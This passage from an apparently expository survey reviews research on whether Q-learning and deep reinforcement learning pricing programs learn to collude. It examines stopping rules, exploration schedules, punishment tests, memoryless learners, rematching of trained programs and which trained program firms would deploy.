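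Cycles matter more when sellers take turns. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argues that competing programs are unlikely to update their prices at exactly the same moment, so he lets two Q-learning programs alternate. With few available prices, they often reach collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly end up in Edgeworth cycles, in which the price falls gradually and then jumps back up. These cycles are generally not equilibria, but average prices are still above the competitive level. A session set to stop only when the price became constant would never end during such a cycle, and a price recorded in a single period would depend on where in the cycle that period fell.

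### High prices that need no threat

Two programs can pass the test without having learned to punish anything. Suppose exploration ends while both programs would choose 1.78 whenever both have just charged 1.78. They charge it again, each earns 0.322, and the entry for 1.78 moves towards 0.322/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.45. No other entry in the row changes, so if all the others are below 6.45, the entry for 1.78 will always remain the highest.

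The table already meets this condition before learning starts. The highest starting value in that row is 6.278, for a price of 1.58. So once the entry for 1.78 rises above 6.278 in both tables, the programs can keep charging 1.78 forever, even if neither has learned how the other would respond to a price cut.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a general version of this. Its theorem requires that, when exploration stops, the high price has the highest learned value in the situations the programs will meet, and that no alternative has a learned value above that of charging the high price forever. Both conditions concern only learned values, so they don't imply that a price cut would be unprofitable. For this reason the paper calls its theorem a stability result. The theorem explains why prices last in sessions like those of Calvano and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the programs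 learned to punish.

Lock-in at high prices also depends on exploration ending. For pricing programs without memory, *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that high prices disappear with probability one in the long run if the programs explore enough.

### Profit before the session ends

Calvano and colleagues also plot the average profit gain over a session, at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The gain starts high because random prices average well above the competitive level. Two sellers that pick prices at random have a profit gain of about 0.50.

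Zero is therefore the wrong baseline while the programs are still exploring. Calvano and colleagues use a hypothetical pair of programs that explore on the same schedule and otherwise charge 1.466, the grid price just below the competitive one. Their demand formula and schedule are enough to calculate what such a pair would earn:

| Observer stops after | Share of picks that are random | Both sellers pick at random | Profit gain of the hypothetical pair |
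| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 periods | 96 percent | 92 percent of periods | 0.47 |
| 100,000 periods | 67 percent | 45 percent of periods | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 periods | 2 percent | 0.03 percent of periods | −0.02 |

A test stopped after 10,000 periods would show prices well above the competitive level and a profit gain of nearly one half, but programs that competed at every opportunity would show almost the same prices and profits.

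At 100,000 periods the baseline has fallen to 0.28. Calvano and colleagues report that their programs rise above it very early, by a small margin that keeps growing. They show the path only as a curve, so the gap at any one period can only be estimated from the graph. They take the gap as a sign that collusion starts long before the session ends.

I don't think the early part of the gap shows that. Against a rival that mostly picks at random, the most profitable price is about 1.58, well above the competitive price. Two programs that had learned only this, and charged 1.58 whenever they weren't exploring, would have a profit gain of about 0.45 at 100,000 periods. That is 0.17 above the baseline without any punishment, so ordinary profit-seeking against a mostly random rival would produce a modest gap at this stage.

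After a million periods the baseline is about zero, so nearly all of the measured gain comes from prices that the programs prefer. Those preferences are still changing, though, and the average session had at least 400,000 periods to go before the last change. An observer at this point could reasonably report that the programs were choosing high prices on purpose, but a forced price cut would test a strategy that the program might later abandon.

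Measuring profit so late is also open to the objection that the programs are supposed to maximise discounted profit. With δ = 0.95, the first 100 periods carry 99.4 percent of the total weight, and profit in period 300 counts for about two ten-millionths as much as profit today. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

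A firm that reprices every few minutes would care about much more than its next 100 prices, so its discount factor δ should be far closer to 1. But raising δ in the experiment doesn't fix this, because Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain starts to fall when δ gets very close to 1, which they describe as a known failure of Q-learning.

### Run lengths in other studies

Some later studies keep the original stopping rule. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, for example, ends a session after 100,000 periods without change, or at a limit of one billion periods. With the original α and β, its sessions took 2,331,775 periods on average, compared with more than 1.5 million in the original market.

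Others run every session for the same number of periods. Frick notes that convergence is hard to define for learning programs, so he fixes the length in advance and studies the average strategies over the last 5,000 periods. Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, simulates auctions in which two suppliers bid for a contract and the lower bid wins. He stops after 100,000 periods without testing whether the strategies have settled.

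| Study | Market | When a session ends | Length in periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calvano and colleagues | Two sellers, 15 prices | No preferred price changes for 100,000 periods, or after one billion | 400,000 to several million |
| *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* | Two sellers that also observe the state of demand | Same rule | 2,331,775 on average |
| *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* | Two sellers without memory, 15 prices | Fixed length, with profits averaged over the last 1,000 periods | 2,000,000 |
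| Tai | Two bidders, 7 possible bids | Fixed length | 100,000 |

Whether a run is long enough depends on the size of the table and the exploration schedule. The auction runs are much shorter than the others, but the programs in them have much less to learn. Seven possible bids give 49 situations and 343 entries, about a tenth of the original table. Tai estimates that random exploration visits each cell 408 times, but he divides the 20,000 random picks by the 49 situations instead of the 343 entries. The formula that Calvano and colleagues use gives about 14 chance visits per entry, compared with about 21 in their own sessions at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. His programs therefore get about two-thirds as many chance visits per entry in 100,000 periods as theirs do in a session 15 times as long.

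The lack of a stability test is a bigger problem. The competitive bid in these auctions is 1/6 of the highest allowed bid, and after 100,000 periods the two bidders averaged about 0.6. With a third bidder the average was about 1/3, which Tai describes as supracompetitive bidding that has survived at a lower level. But programs that bid at random average 1/2, so the three-bidder average had fallen from its starting point. It might have levelled off at 1/3 or still have been falling towards 1/6. Stopping after a fixed number of periods doesn't show which, unless the experimenter also checks whether bids or strategies were still changing.

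The original rule also has a weakness, because it defines the profit gain only for sessions that pass the test. This hardly matters when nearly all sessions pass, but if many failed, the average would leave out the markets that had not settled.

### When firms choose how much to explore

All of these results depend on an exploration schedule that the experimenter sets for both programs, whereas a real firm would choose its own. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Ivan Conjeaud makes that choice part of the game. Each of two firms first picks a constant exploration rate, from 0 to 1, for its Q-learning program. The programs then play each other forever, without memory of past prices, and each firm receives its program's average profit per period.

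Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this game both firms earn more than the competitive profit. He calls such outcomes collusive, which is the loose definition, since programs without memory can't respond to a rival's last price. The proof turns on what happens if firm A switches exploration off while firm B keeps exploring:

1. Sooner or later, B's program charges the competitive price for so many periods in a row that every higher price looks worse than the competitive one in A's table. A's program never explores, so it stays at the competitive price from then on.
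2. B's program learns that the competitive price is its best reply, but it still makes random picks. Each one costs B money and sends customers to A.
3. A therefore earns more than the competitive profit. Any firm facing a rival that explores can secure this by switching its own exploration off, so it would never settle for the competitive profit or less.

If neither program explores, both firms still earn more than the competitive profit on average, because some starting tables lock the programs into high prices.

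The proof doesn't establish how much firms would explore, so Conjeaud simulated 1,600 pairs of exploration rates in a market much like the original one, with 50 runs for each pair. Prices were highest at moderate rates. He found one equilibrium in which neither firm explores and another in which both explore more than would maximise their joint profit. He explains this over-exploration using a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. There, the program that explores more learns sooner that defecting is profitable, and it gains while the other is still cooperating.

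Calvano and colleagues had suggested studying a game in which firms choose α and β. They report in their appendix sessions in which the two programs explore on different schedules. Halving one program's β, so that it explores for longer, lowered the average profit gain from 0.85 to 0.77, and doubling it lowered the gain to 0.80. The program that explored more did worse than its rival, the opposite of what Conjeaud found. The results don't contradict each other, because Calvano's programs have a memory and gradually stop exploring, while Conjeaud's do neither. But they leave it unclear whether a firm would want to explore more or less than its rival, and so which schedule a realistic test should use.

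Constant exploration can also keep strategies from settling. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations, pairs of programs can alternate indefinitely between phases of cooperation and defection, so a rule that required 100,000 periods without a change might never end such a session. Other pairs never start to cooperate. When Conjeaud ran 1,000 pairs for 100,000 periods with identical settings, one group alternated and the other didn't. A single run stopped at that point could show cooperation or defection, depending on which group the pair belonged to and which phase it was in.

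## Do high prices last when the simulation runs longer?

A test that ends too early can miss collusion that would have formed later, but it can also record high prices that would soon have disappeared. In Conjeaud's prisoner's dilemma simulations, for example, some pairs kept switching between cooperation and defection. A longer run tests whether a high price lasts only if the programs keep experimenting, because two programs can stay locked in at a high price once they rarely try others.

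### Programs that cannot punish

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao study programs that never stop experimenting. The programs have no memory, so they can't punish a rival, and any high prices two of them reach only look like collusion.

Two sellers with no costs offer an identical product to customers who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller serves everyone, and equal prices split the market. The sellers choose from 100 prices between 0.1 and 1, and the competitive price on this grid is 0.1. If both charge 0.80, each earns 0.40, and a seller that slightly undercuts the other almost doubles its profit.

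Xu and Zhao prove that without exploration, the programs always end up repeating one common price, which can be any price on the grid. They then let each program pick a price at random with a small constant probability ε, and prove that the long-run share of time spent away from the competitive price shrinks towards zero as ε does.

The proof depends on how many random picks it takes to dislodge a price. One well-placed pick is enough to start a move away from any common price above 0.1, but moving away from the competitive price of 0.1 takes two in the same period. With δ = 0.9, the entry for 0.1 is 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. A program that raises its price alone sells nothing, so its entry for the higher price settles at 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the entry for 0.1. At ε = 10⁻⁵, one program or the other strays about once every 50,000 periods, but both stray in the same period only about once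 every ten billion.

### Why the fall takes so long

Q-learning values each price as if the program will return to its best price next period. Suppose δ = 0.9 and both programs charge 0.80, so the entry for 0.80 is 0.40/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0. If program A picks 0.20 at random, it serves the whole market and earns 0.20. The fresh estimate for 0.20 is 0.20 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.8. But a program that kept charging 0.20 would earn at most 0.20 per period, which is worth only 2.0. The entry for 0.20 is therefore inflated, and the inflation interrupts the price war that should bring prices down:

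1. Program B picks 0.70 at random, undercuts A and earns 0.70. The fresh estimate is 0.70 + 3.6 = 4.3, so 0.70 can become B's preferred price.
2. A now sells nothing at 0.80. Its entry for 0.80 falls until another entry is higher, and A moves to that price.
3. If the inflated entry for 0.20 is next in line, A drops to 0.20. It wins every customer but earns too little to support the entry, which also falls.
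4. B now sells nothing at 0.70, so its entry for 0.70 falls too. Both programs give up their prices and move back to higher ones.

Prices are back where they started, but A's entry for 0.20 is lower than it was before the price war. If this cycle repeated enough times, every inflated entry would fall and only the competitive price would remain. However, the entry rises again whenever A is back at a high price and randomly picks 0.20.

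Xu and Zhao approximate this as a random walk. The competitive outcome is L steps away. Each unit of time, a random pick moves the pair one step closer with probability f or one step back with probability b, or leaves it where it is. The expected time to arrive is

T = L/(f − b) + b/(f − b)² × [ (b/f)^L − 1 ].

One unit of T is 1/ε periods, in which each program makes one random pick on average. T grows roughly in proportion to L if f is larger than b, and exponentially with L if b is larger.

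To estimate L, f and b, they needed sessions that ran all the way to the competitive outcome. They set ε to 10⁻¹⁰, so each program explores about once in ten billion periods, and simulating every period would be hopeless. But nothing random happens between two picks. Once both programs have settled on a price, a formula gives the value of its entry after any number of further periods, and the simulation can jump to the next pick. They ran 100 sessions for each setting, and the random-walk model explained 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the average times. When both programs pick any price at random, their estimates are

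L = 0.116 × [α(1 − δ)]^(−1.563), f = 0.037 + 0.347αδ, b = 0.031 + 0.609αδ.

With α = 0.15, these rounded estimates give the following times:

| Discount factor δ | Steps to the competitive outcome (L) | Random picks per program (T) | Periods if ε = 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | about 600 | 60 million |
| 0.8 | 28 | about 400,000 | 40 billion |
| 0.9 | 82 | about 7 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
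| 0.95 | 243 | roughly 10³⁵ | roughly 10⁴⁰ |

The estimates come from simulations with αδ of at most 0.1, so every row after the first is an extrapolation, and the last is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Xu and Zhao report that their own extrapolations stayed close to new simulations. The time grows faster than exponentially in δ because it is exponential in L, and L rises steeply as δ approaches 1.

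For comparison, a program in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, makes about 250,000 random picks in total. Their market is different and their programs have memory, so the table doesn't predict how their prices would behave. It does show that an experimenter can wait a very long time for a price to fall and still not know whether it is permanent.

T is also a poor guide to prices along the way. Xu and Zhao stop counting only when the value of every price above 0.1 has fallen below that of the competitive price, so that no single random pick can dislodge it. Two programs could charge low prices for a long time before meeting that condition. The recorded times may also understate how long the process takes, because they leave out the slowest cases. When both programs explored at random, 71 of the 960 combinations of settings hadn't finished when the simulation reached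 its cap.

A slower learner doesn't necessarily hold high prices for longer. Lowering α increases L, but it also reduces the inflation that each random pick can restore. As α falls, the time high prices last first rises, then drops sharply, then rises again at δ = 0.75, but only rises at δ = 0.5.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that exploration never ends, but in most simulations it fades. The theorem also assumes that every price keeps a similar chance of being tried. Under Boltzmann exploration, however, a program rarely tries prices with low entries, and those are often the competitive prices that could end a high-price phase. Xu and Zhao leave this case out and point to a 2024 result by Arthur Dolgopolov that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be the stable long-run outcome under Boltzmann exploration.

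How fast prices fall depends on how much a seller gains by undercutting. Xu and Zhao show this by rerunning a prisoner's dilemma from Banchio and Mantegazza (2022). With ε = 0.1 and 100,000 periods, programs cooperated only if cheating on a cooperative partner added about 100 percent or less to the payoff. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a billion periods, that limit fell to about 25 percent. When they also cut α to a tenth and ran the programs for ten billion periods, it fell to about 11 percent. Much of the cooperation in the shorter runs therefore does not last at these lower values of ε and α.

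In the logit market, undercutting the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by only 22 percent. When all sellers charge 1.70, the gain from undercutting is about 6 percent. If the same relation holds in this market, high prices between memoryless programs should be harder to dislodge than in the market with identical products. Xu and Zhao say that a companion paper extends their analysis to logit demand.

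The largest gap concerns programs with memory. They can punish each other, so a high price may be an equilibrium that further learning would not undo. *reinforcement learning and collusion* (2023) analyses programs that condition on what they have observed, in a market where firms choose quantities, and shows that their long-run strategies are the stable points of a differential equation. Programs that condition only on last period's price can learn the competitive outcome, but the paper also gives conditions on the market and on what the programs observe under which they can't. So no general result shows that high prices between programs with memory must eventually fall.

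### Two prices and one period of memory

*Artificial Collusion*, by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, studies a two-price market small enough to check every pair of strategies. Of the 256 pairs, at most three are equilibria at any given values of δ and ε: always charging the low price, punishing a price cut forever, and the forgiving strategy that restores cooperation after a price cut.

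About 43 percent of sessions ended in one of the two punishment equilibria, but by the end both programs were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, averaged over sessions. Even if the programs in a punishment equilibrium always charged the high price, at least 32 of those 75 percentage points must have come from sessions with other pairs of strategies. On this evidence, den Boer and colleagues reject the claim that the programs systematically learn to collude.

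Extending these sessions would not separate the two groups. With β = 10⁻⁴, fewer than 1 pick in 1,000 is random after 80,000 periods, so a pair that reached the high price by chance has almost no chance to discover that a price cut would be profitable. When den Boer and colleagues kept exploration at a constant 10 percent, far fewer sessions settled on a punishment strategy. But that experiment can't show which high prices would have lasted, because constant random picks also disrupt strategies that rely on punishment.

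They also tested firms that care more about the distant future. δ has to be about 0.999975 for profits 400,000 periods away to carry any real weight. But as δ approached 1 in the two-price market, the share of sessions ending in a punishment equilibrium fell to zero, and lowering β tenfold didn't prevent this. In the 15-price market, the profit gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 over the same range. They attribute much of that to a price grid that lies mostly above the competitive price, since the gain fell further when the grid was centred on the competitive price. So the profit gain can stay high at values of δ where, at least with two prices, the programs don't learn to punish.

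High prices may also end because one firm changes its software. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that has no memory and is more likely to choose prices that have earned more. At δ = 0.9999, Exp3 had a discounted profit gain of 0.62 and its Q-learning rival 0.26, compared with 0.49 each when both firms used Q-learning. They conclude that a rational firm would have reason to switch to Exp3.

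This is weaker evidence about settled collusion than it looks, because the comparison covers only the first 84,516 periods. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a Q-learning program still chooses at random 71 percent of the time after that many periods. The 0.49 is almost exactly what two random sellers would earn on this grid. Exp3 beat a program that was still mostly exploring, which doesn't show how Exp3 would do against one that had already learned to punish.

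### The reply from memoryless and short-sighted programs

If high prices came from poor learning, they should also appear when programs can't punish rivals for cutting prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found this in 2021. Their programs had no memory, so they couldn't punish, and they sold identical products with a unit cost of 2 to customers who would buy at any price below 10. Programs that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged settled on prices well above cost.

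Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the high prices resulted from the way these programs explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used very high starting entries to make the programs explore, but such exploration stops once the entries come into line with experience. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a unit cost of 1, customers who pay up to 2, and 15 prices. Programs with high starting entries again ended well above cost. Programs that explored at random nearly always reached 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never ended more than one step higher.

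In the published version of *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) also tested programs that could remember the last period's prices but put little weight, δ, on future profit. When δ is close to zero, punishment can't deter these programs. Random explorers then priced competitively, and their prices rose only as δ increased, until they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. Programs with high starting entries charged high prices at every δ. When one program was forced to cut its price, patient random explorers retaliated, but memoryless or short-sighted programs did not.

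They conclude that random exploration produces genuine collusion, and that "spurious" collusion, their term for seeming collusion, comes mainly from high starting entries. If high starting entries produce high prices even between short-sighted programs, then the 98 percent profit gain in their own 2020 variation, which used high starting entries and no random picks, is poor evidence that the programs had learned to punish.

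The test with short-sighted programs is less decisive than it seems. Xu and Zhao's programs have no memory, so they can't punish a rival for past price cuts, yet they also hold high prices for longer as the discount factor δ rises. In Q-learning, δ sets how much of the highest estimated value goes into each update, so it affects learning even when it plays no part in deterring a rival. Both explanations, deterrence and learning, therefore predict lower prices when δ is low.

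Removing memory while keeping δ high is a better test. In Calvano and colleagues' runs on the original logit market, the profit gain was under 20 percent for programs without memory, compared with 85 percent for programs with it. They don't state the δ of the memoryless runs, but if it was the usual 0.95, poor learning alone can't account for most of the gap. The low profit gain also suggests that memoryless programs can come close to competitive prices long before they meet Xu and Zhao's strict condition for having reached them.

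The patient programs in the 2023 test may not have learned well. The paper reports only one exploration setting, β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, which makes exploration fade a hundred times faster than in the closely studied 2020 sessions. For programs with memory and 15 prices, random exploration would visit each entry in the learning table about 0.2 times on average, compared with about 21 times in the 2020 sessions. It therefore seems unlikely that the programs explored punishment thoroughly, even if they did retaliate after a forced price cut.

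### Where seeming collusion comes from, and how long it could last

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), the programs also reached high prices without any punishment mechanism, though usually short of full collusion. The study used Boltzmann exploration, in which a "temperature" sets how random the programs' choices are. Calvano and colleagues, who now give a more specific reason for the result than they did in 2020, say the temperature was lowered so quickly that it undermined learning. As the temperature approaches zero, the programs stop trying anything but their preferred quantity. The high prices would then last however long the simulation ran, and only slower cooling could show whether they were temporary.

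A different remedy is to let a program learn from prices it did not charge. Suppose both sellers charge 0.80 in Xu and Zhao's market. A program that has the demand formula can work out that a slightly lower price would have earned nearly 0.80 instead of 0.40, and correct its entry for that price without having tried it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that update every entry in this way quickly reached the competitive price. Xu and Zhao prove that, in their class of games, such programs can settle only at that price, whatever their starting entries and even without exploration. When programs learn this way, high prices last only briefly, if they appear at all.

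This result depends on what the programs are told about the market. Calvano and colleagues point out that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had told their programs to expect rivals to compete. Genuine collusion still emerged where punishment was feasible. In auctions with three unequal bidders, Decarolis and colleagues found that updating every entry reduced competition. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the game having several equilibria, a case their theorem doesn't cover.

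Xavier Lambin's 2024 paper *Less than meets the eye* attributes apparent collusion to programs experimenting at the same time. If one program experiments while its rival does not, it can discover that undercutting pays, which can break any high price but not the competitive one. If both experiment, each learns from results distorted by the other's random prices. Xu and Zhao note that programs could still move from one high price to another, so this argument alone doesn't show that prices end up at the competitive level, which they go on to prove.

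Lambin's test case is a firm that enters a market after the incumbent has finished exploring. Only the entrant experiments, and prices fall to the competitive level. Xu and Zhao's simulations give an idea of how long this takes, measured in units of 1/ε periods:

| How the two programs explore | Median time | Longest average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pick any price at random | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
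| One picks at random, the other never explores | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| Both try only their best reply | 560 | 84,000 |
| One picks at random, the other tries only its best reply | 57 | 5,100 |

Stopping the incumbent's program from exploring eliminates the extremely long waits for competitive prices, though it doesn't shorten the typical wait. The program's inflated entries can no longer recover, so they fall steadily until it settles on the competitive price, and the entrant follows. This effect would disappear if the incumbent's program started exploring again whenever a new rival appeared, because both programs would then be exploring at the same time.

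## Can faster or pretrained learners collude sooner?

Q-learning is slow partly because its table treats each price as unrelated to the others, and partly because each session starts with nothing learned. A firm could instead use an algorithm that applies what it learns about one price to nearby prices, or train its program in simulation before putting it on the market. Both can bring collusion sooner, but the collusive prices tend to be lower or to depend on who the rival is.

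### Learning about nearby prices together

The prices 1.70 and 1.74 are neighbours on the original grid and earn almost the same profit against any given rival price, but a Q-learning program learns nothing about one from trying the other. Calvano and colleagues expected that an algorithm would learn faster if it also updated neighbouring entries in the Q-table. They started with Q-learning anyway, because the faster methods need design choices, such as the shape of a neural network, that have no economic meaning.

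Frick tested this conjecture in the same two-seller market with an algorithm called average-reward soft actor-critic. Two neural networks replace the table. The critic estimates the long-run value of charging any price after any pair of last-period prices, and the actor picks the price. Adjusting one weight in the critic shifts its estimates for many prices, so a profit observed at 1.70 also changes the estimate for 1.74. Prices can take any value in the range, not just 15. In each period, the program goes through these steps:

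1. The actor takes last period's two prices and returns a mean and a spread. The program draws its price from a bell curve with that mean and spread, squeezed into the allowed range.
2. The program stores a record of last period's prices, its own new price, its profit and both new prices. It keeps the latest 100,000 records.
3. It draws 128 records at random from the store.
4. It checks how random its pricing is against a fixed target. If pricing has become too predictable, it raises the bonus for randomness, and otherwise it lowers it.
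5. It moves the actor towards prices that the critic values highly, counting the bonus.
6. It corrects the critic towards a fresh estimate:

fresh estimate = profit − average profit + value of the next situation + bonus for randomness

The program prices at random for the first 128 periods and has no exploration schedule after that. The bonus lets it price almost predictably where one price is clearly best and vary its prices more where the best price is less clear. It also learns more from each observation by reusing stored records, whereas a Q-learning program discards each observation after one use. It draws 128 records per period, or about 6.4 million over 50,000 periods.

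The formula has no discount factor. Frick calculates that with δ = 0.99 and half-hour periods, profit a year away would have a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Maximising average profit per period avoids this discounting, and so avoids den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learning only learns to collude on timescales the firm doesn't care about. But the average is taken over an infinite future, so a finite learning phase doesn't affect it, however long and costly, although a real firm would care about that cost.

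### What 50,000 periods produce

Frick reports that in his own experiments these programs can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. His runs had a fixed length, so 50,000 isn't the number of periods the programs needed to pass a stability test. He knows of only one earlier speed-up of this kind, a 2021 paper by Matthias Hettich that replaced the Q-learning table with a neural network in the same market. Frick gives no period count for Hettich's method and considers it still too slow to make collusion commercially plausible.

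To compare this with real markets, Frick assumes that a period lasts one hour, the average time between price changes in a study of German petrol stations. At that rate, 50,000 periods take about six years.

The faster programs also collude less. Across 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. The average is less than two sellers would gain by pricing at random. Frick puts that gain at 40 percent, and it is about 50 percent on the original 15-price grid.

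To test whether the programs had learned to punish, Frick froze the networks and forced one seller to cut its price for one period to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. After 50,000 periods of training, the cut was unprofitable overall in 36 percent of tests. In those cases, the rival typically punished for one period, and both prices then rose back gradually.

| Periods of training | Price cuts that did not pay | 95 percent interval |
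| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 41 percent | 35–49 percent |
| 30,000 | 29 percent | 23–36 percent |
| 50,000 | 36 percent | 30–43 percent |

The share was no lower at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Near that level, a seller has almost nothing to gain from switching to its best price, so a cut can be unprofitable even if the rival would never punish it. The case for learned collusion at 50,000 periods therefore depends on a high price and an unprofitable cut occurring in the same run. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent, so a program that had learned no punishment lost little by keeping its price unchanged.

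Frick focuses on the runs that passed this test and acknowledges that doing so overstates how reliably the programs learn to collude. He also repeated the forced price cut for five periods in a row, and 83 percent of the cuts that had been unprofitable when made once were still unprofitable. Programs that had learned to punish tended to keep doing so in longer runs until their stores of records filled up with identical entries. Each store holds 100,000 records, so a run of 50,000 periods ends before the store is full and can't show whether punishment continues after that.

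Adding sellers slows learning. With three sellers, the average profit gain was about 25 percent after a similar time. With four, the programs needed about 100,000 periods before a sizable share of price cuts became unprofitable.

### Deep learners that price competitively

Other researchers have found that neural networks make pricing programs more competitive. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with two common alternatives. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a neural network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts its pricing strategy directly in small steps, using only data from the current version of that strategy.

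Tabular Q-learning, DQN and PPO each set prices in the logit market and in two markets with identical products, one of which limited how much each firm could produce. Tabular Q-learning tended to reach higher prices, and the two sellers' prices were often further apart. DQN and PPO generally settled closer to the competitive price, and prices above it were even less likely when one seller used DQN and the other PPO.

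The same group had found more mixed results a year earlier. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic, the family Frick's algorithm belongs to. All of them colluded in the market with limited capacity. In the logit market, some runs were collusive and others competitive. With identical products and no capacity limit, one version of PPO reached both kinds of outcome, while the other algorithms either colluded or settled at two different prices. Algorithms that learn only from their current strategy colluded less overall, which the group attributes to how they explore.

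Deng and colleagues call any price above the competitive level collusive, so neither study shows whether a seller would have punished a price cut.

Results for PPO conflict. In Frick's logit market, PPO reached a profit gain above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods, a tenth of the time he gave his soft actor-critic programs. However, the PPO programs had learned to price high whatever the rival did, which a rival could exploit. Deng and colleagues found that PPO priced close to the competitive level. Frick reports his result only in a footnote, with too little detail to tell whether the difference comes from the range of prices, the network settings or something else. A 5,000-period test of PPO could therefore find either near-monopoly or near-competitive profits.

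A fast learner doesn't necessarily collude sooner, because it can also find out sooner that undercutting is profitable. For example, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave some programs the demand formula, and those programs quickly learned to charge the competitive price.

### Meeting a new partner

Training in simulation moves the long learning phase out of the market. But Calvano and colleagues point out that different pairs of sellers may learn to coordinate in different ways. A program trained against one partner may therefore have learned little that helps it collude with another.

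Calvano and colleagues took pricing programs that had settled at an average profit gain of 85 percent and put them in new pairs. The programs kept learning but no longer made random price choices. The profit gain fell to about 20 percent because each program kept trying prices that had worked with its old partner. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. When the researchers switched random choices back on, the profit gain returned to its original level.

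Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with learning switched off, to see how the programs would price using only what they had already learned. They trained 1,024 pairs on the 15-price grid and then formed 2,000 new pairs at random. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both sellers charged those average prices, their profit gains would be about 86 percent before the re-pairing and 22 percent after, almost exactly the fall that Calvano and colleagues saw before their programs relearned. The price fell just as much when the programs in a new pair had previously settled on the same price.

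Most of the programs also failed to cooperate with a seller scripted to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each program with a seller that charged a cooperative price until undercut, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it.

They also describe work by Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn, who rematched programs with learning turned off on a 20-price grid and found that prices returned to the competitive level on average. Collusion did carry over to new partners when each program's only input was its own last price. But those programs couldn't detect a rival's price cut, so they can't have been punishing one.

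In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) found that changing partners during training lowers prices, so training against several partners may not help a program that learns to coordinate with only one. Four learners, each setting prices with a small Q-learning table, traded for 8,000 rounds in 16 parallel markets. They either kept the same partner throughout or drew a new one at random about every 50 rounds. Averaged over training, keeping the same partner raised the profit gain by 0.27.

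The effect of a stable partner didn't depend on punishment, because it also appeared when the learners couldn't see their rivals' prices. In that condition it lasted to the end of training. When prices were visible, it shrank with longer training until it was indistinguishable from zero, so a test that stopped early would have overstated it.

### Choosing which trained program to deploy

A firm that expects to face unfamiliar rivals would choose its program with that in mind. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) model this choice as a game. Each firm picks a type of trained program and how quickly that program keeps learning, and the firm's payoff is what the program earns against the other firm's program.

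They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and gave each of the 1,000 resulting pricing strategies two scores. The first is how much the strategy earns with its training partner, averaged over all possible starting prices. The second is how much it earns against a rival that knows the strategy and responds as profitably as possible.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the second score matters. A player who always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner but loses to one who always defects. A player who copies the other's last move does well in both tests, because the best response to this strategy is to cooperate.

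Luo and colleagues then sorted the strategies into three groups:

- *Less colluding* strategies earned little with their training partners but were moderately hard to exploit.
- *Colluding* strategies earned a lot with their partners and were easy to exploit.
- *Robust colluding* strategies scored in the top third on both.

They combined these groups with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 and added a randomly initialised program, for ten options in all. They then drew one program for each option, played the programs against each other for 10,000 periods and entered the profits in a payoff table. They repeated this with fresh draws, never matching a program with its own training partner, and looked for pairs of options where neither firm would gain by switching alone.

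Collusion persisted when both firms had a cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both firms used colluding programs that learned at the fastest rate, and the profit gain was about 70 percent. In another, the firms mixed several options, and the profit gain was about 50 percent. The table shows the composition of the mixed equilibria that Luo and colleagues report for different conditions.

| Condition | Less colluding | Colluding | Robust colluding | Effect on collusion |
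| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms have a cost of 1 | 0 percent | 49 percent | 51 percent | Profit gain of about 50 percent |
| Both firms have a cost of 0.8 | 23 percent | 25 percent | 53 percent | Lower |
| Unequal costs: the firm with a cost of 1 | 0 percent | 24 percent | 76 percent | Does not persist |
| Unequal costs: the firm with a cost of 0.8 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | Does not persist |
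| Both costs 1, firms may also choose lower starting values | Not offered | 0 percent | 100 percent | Lower |
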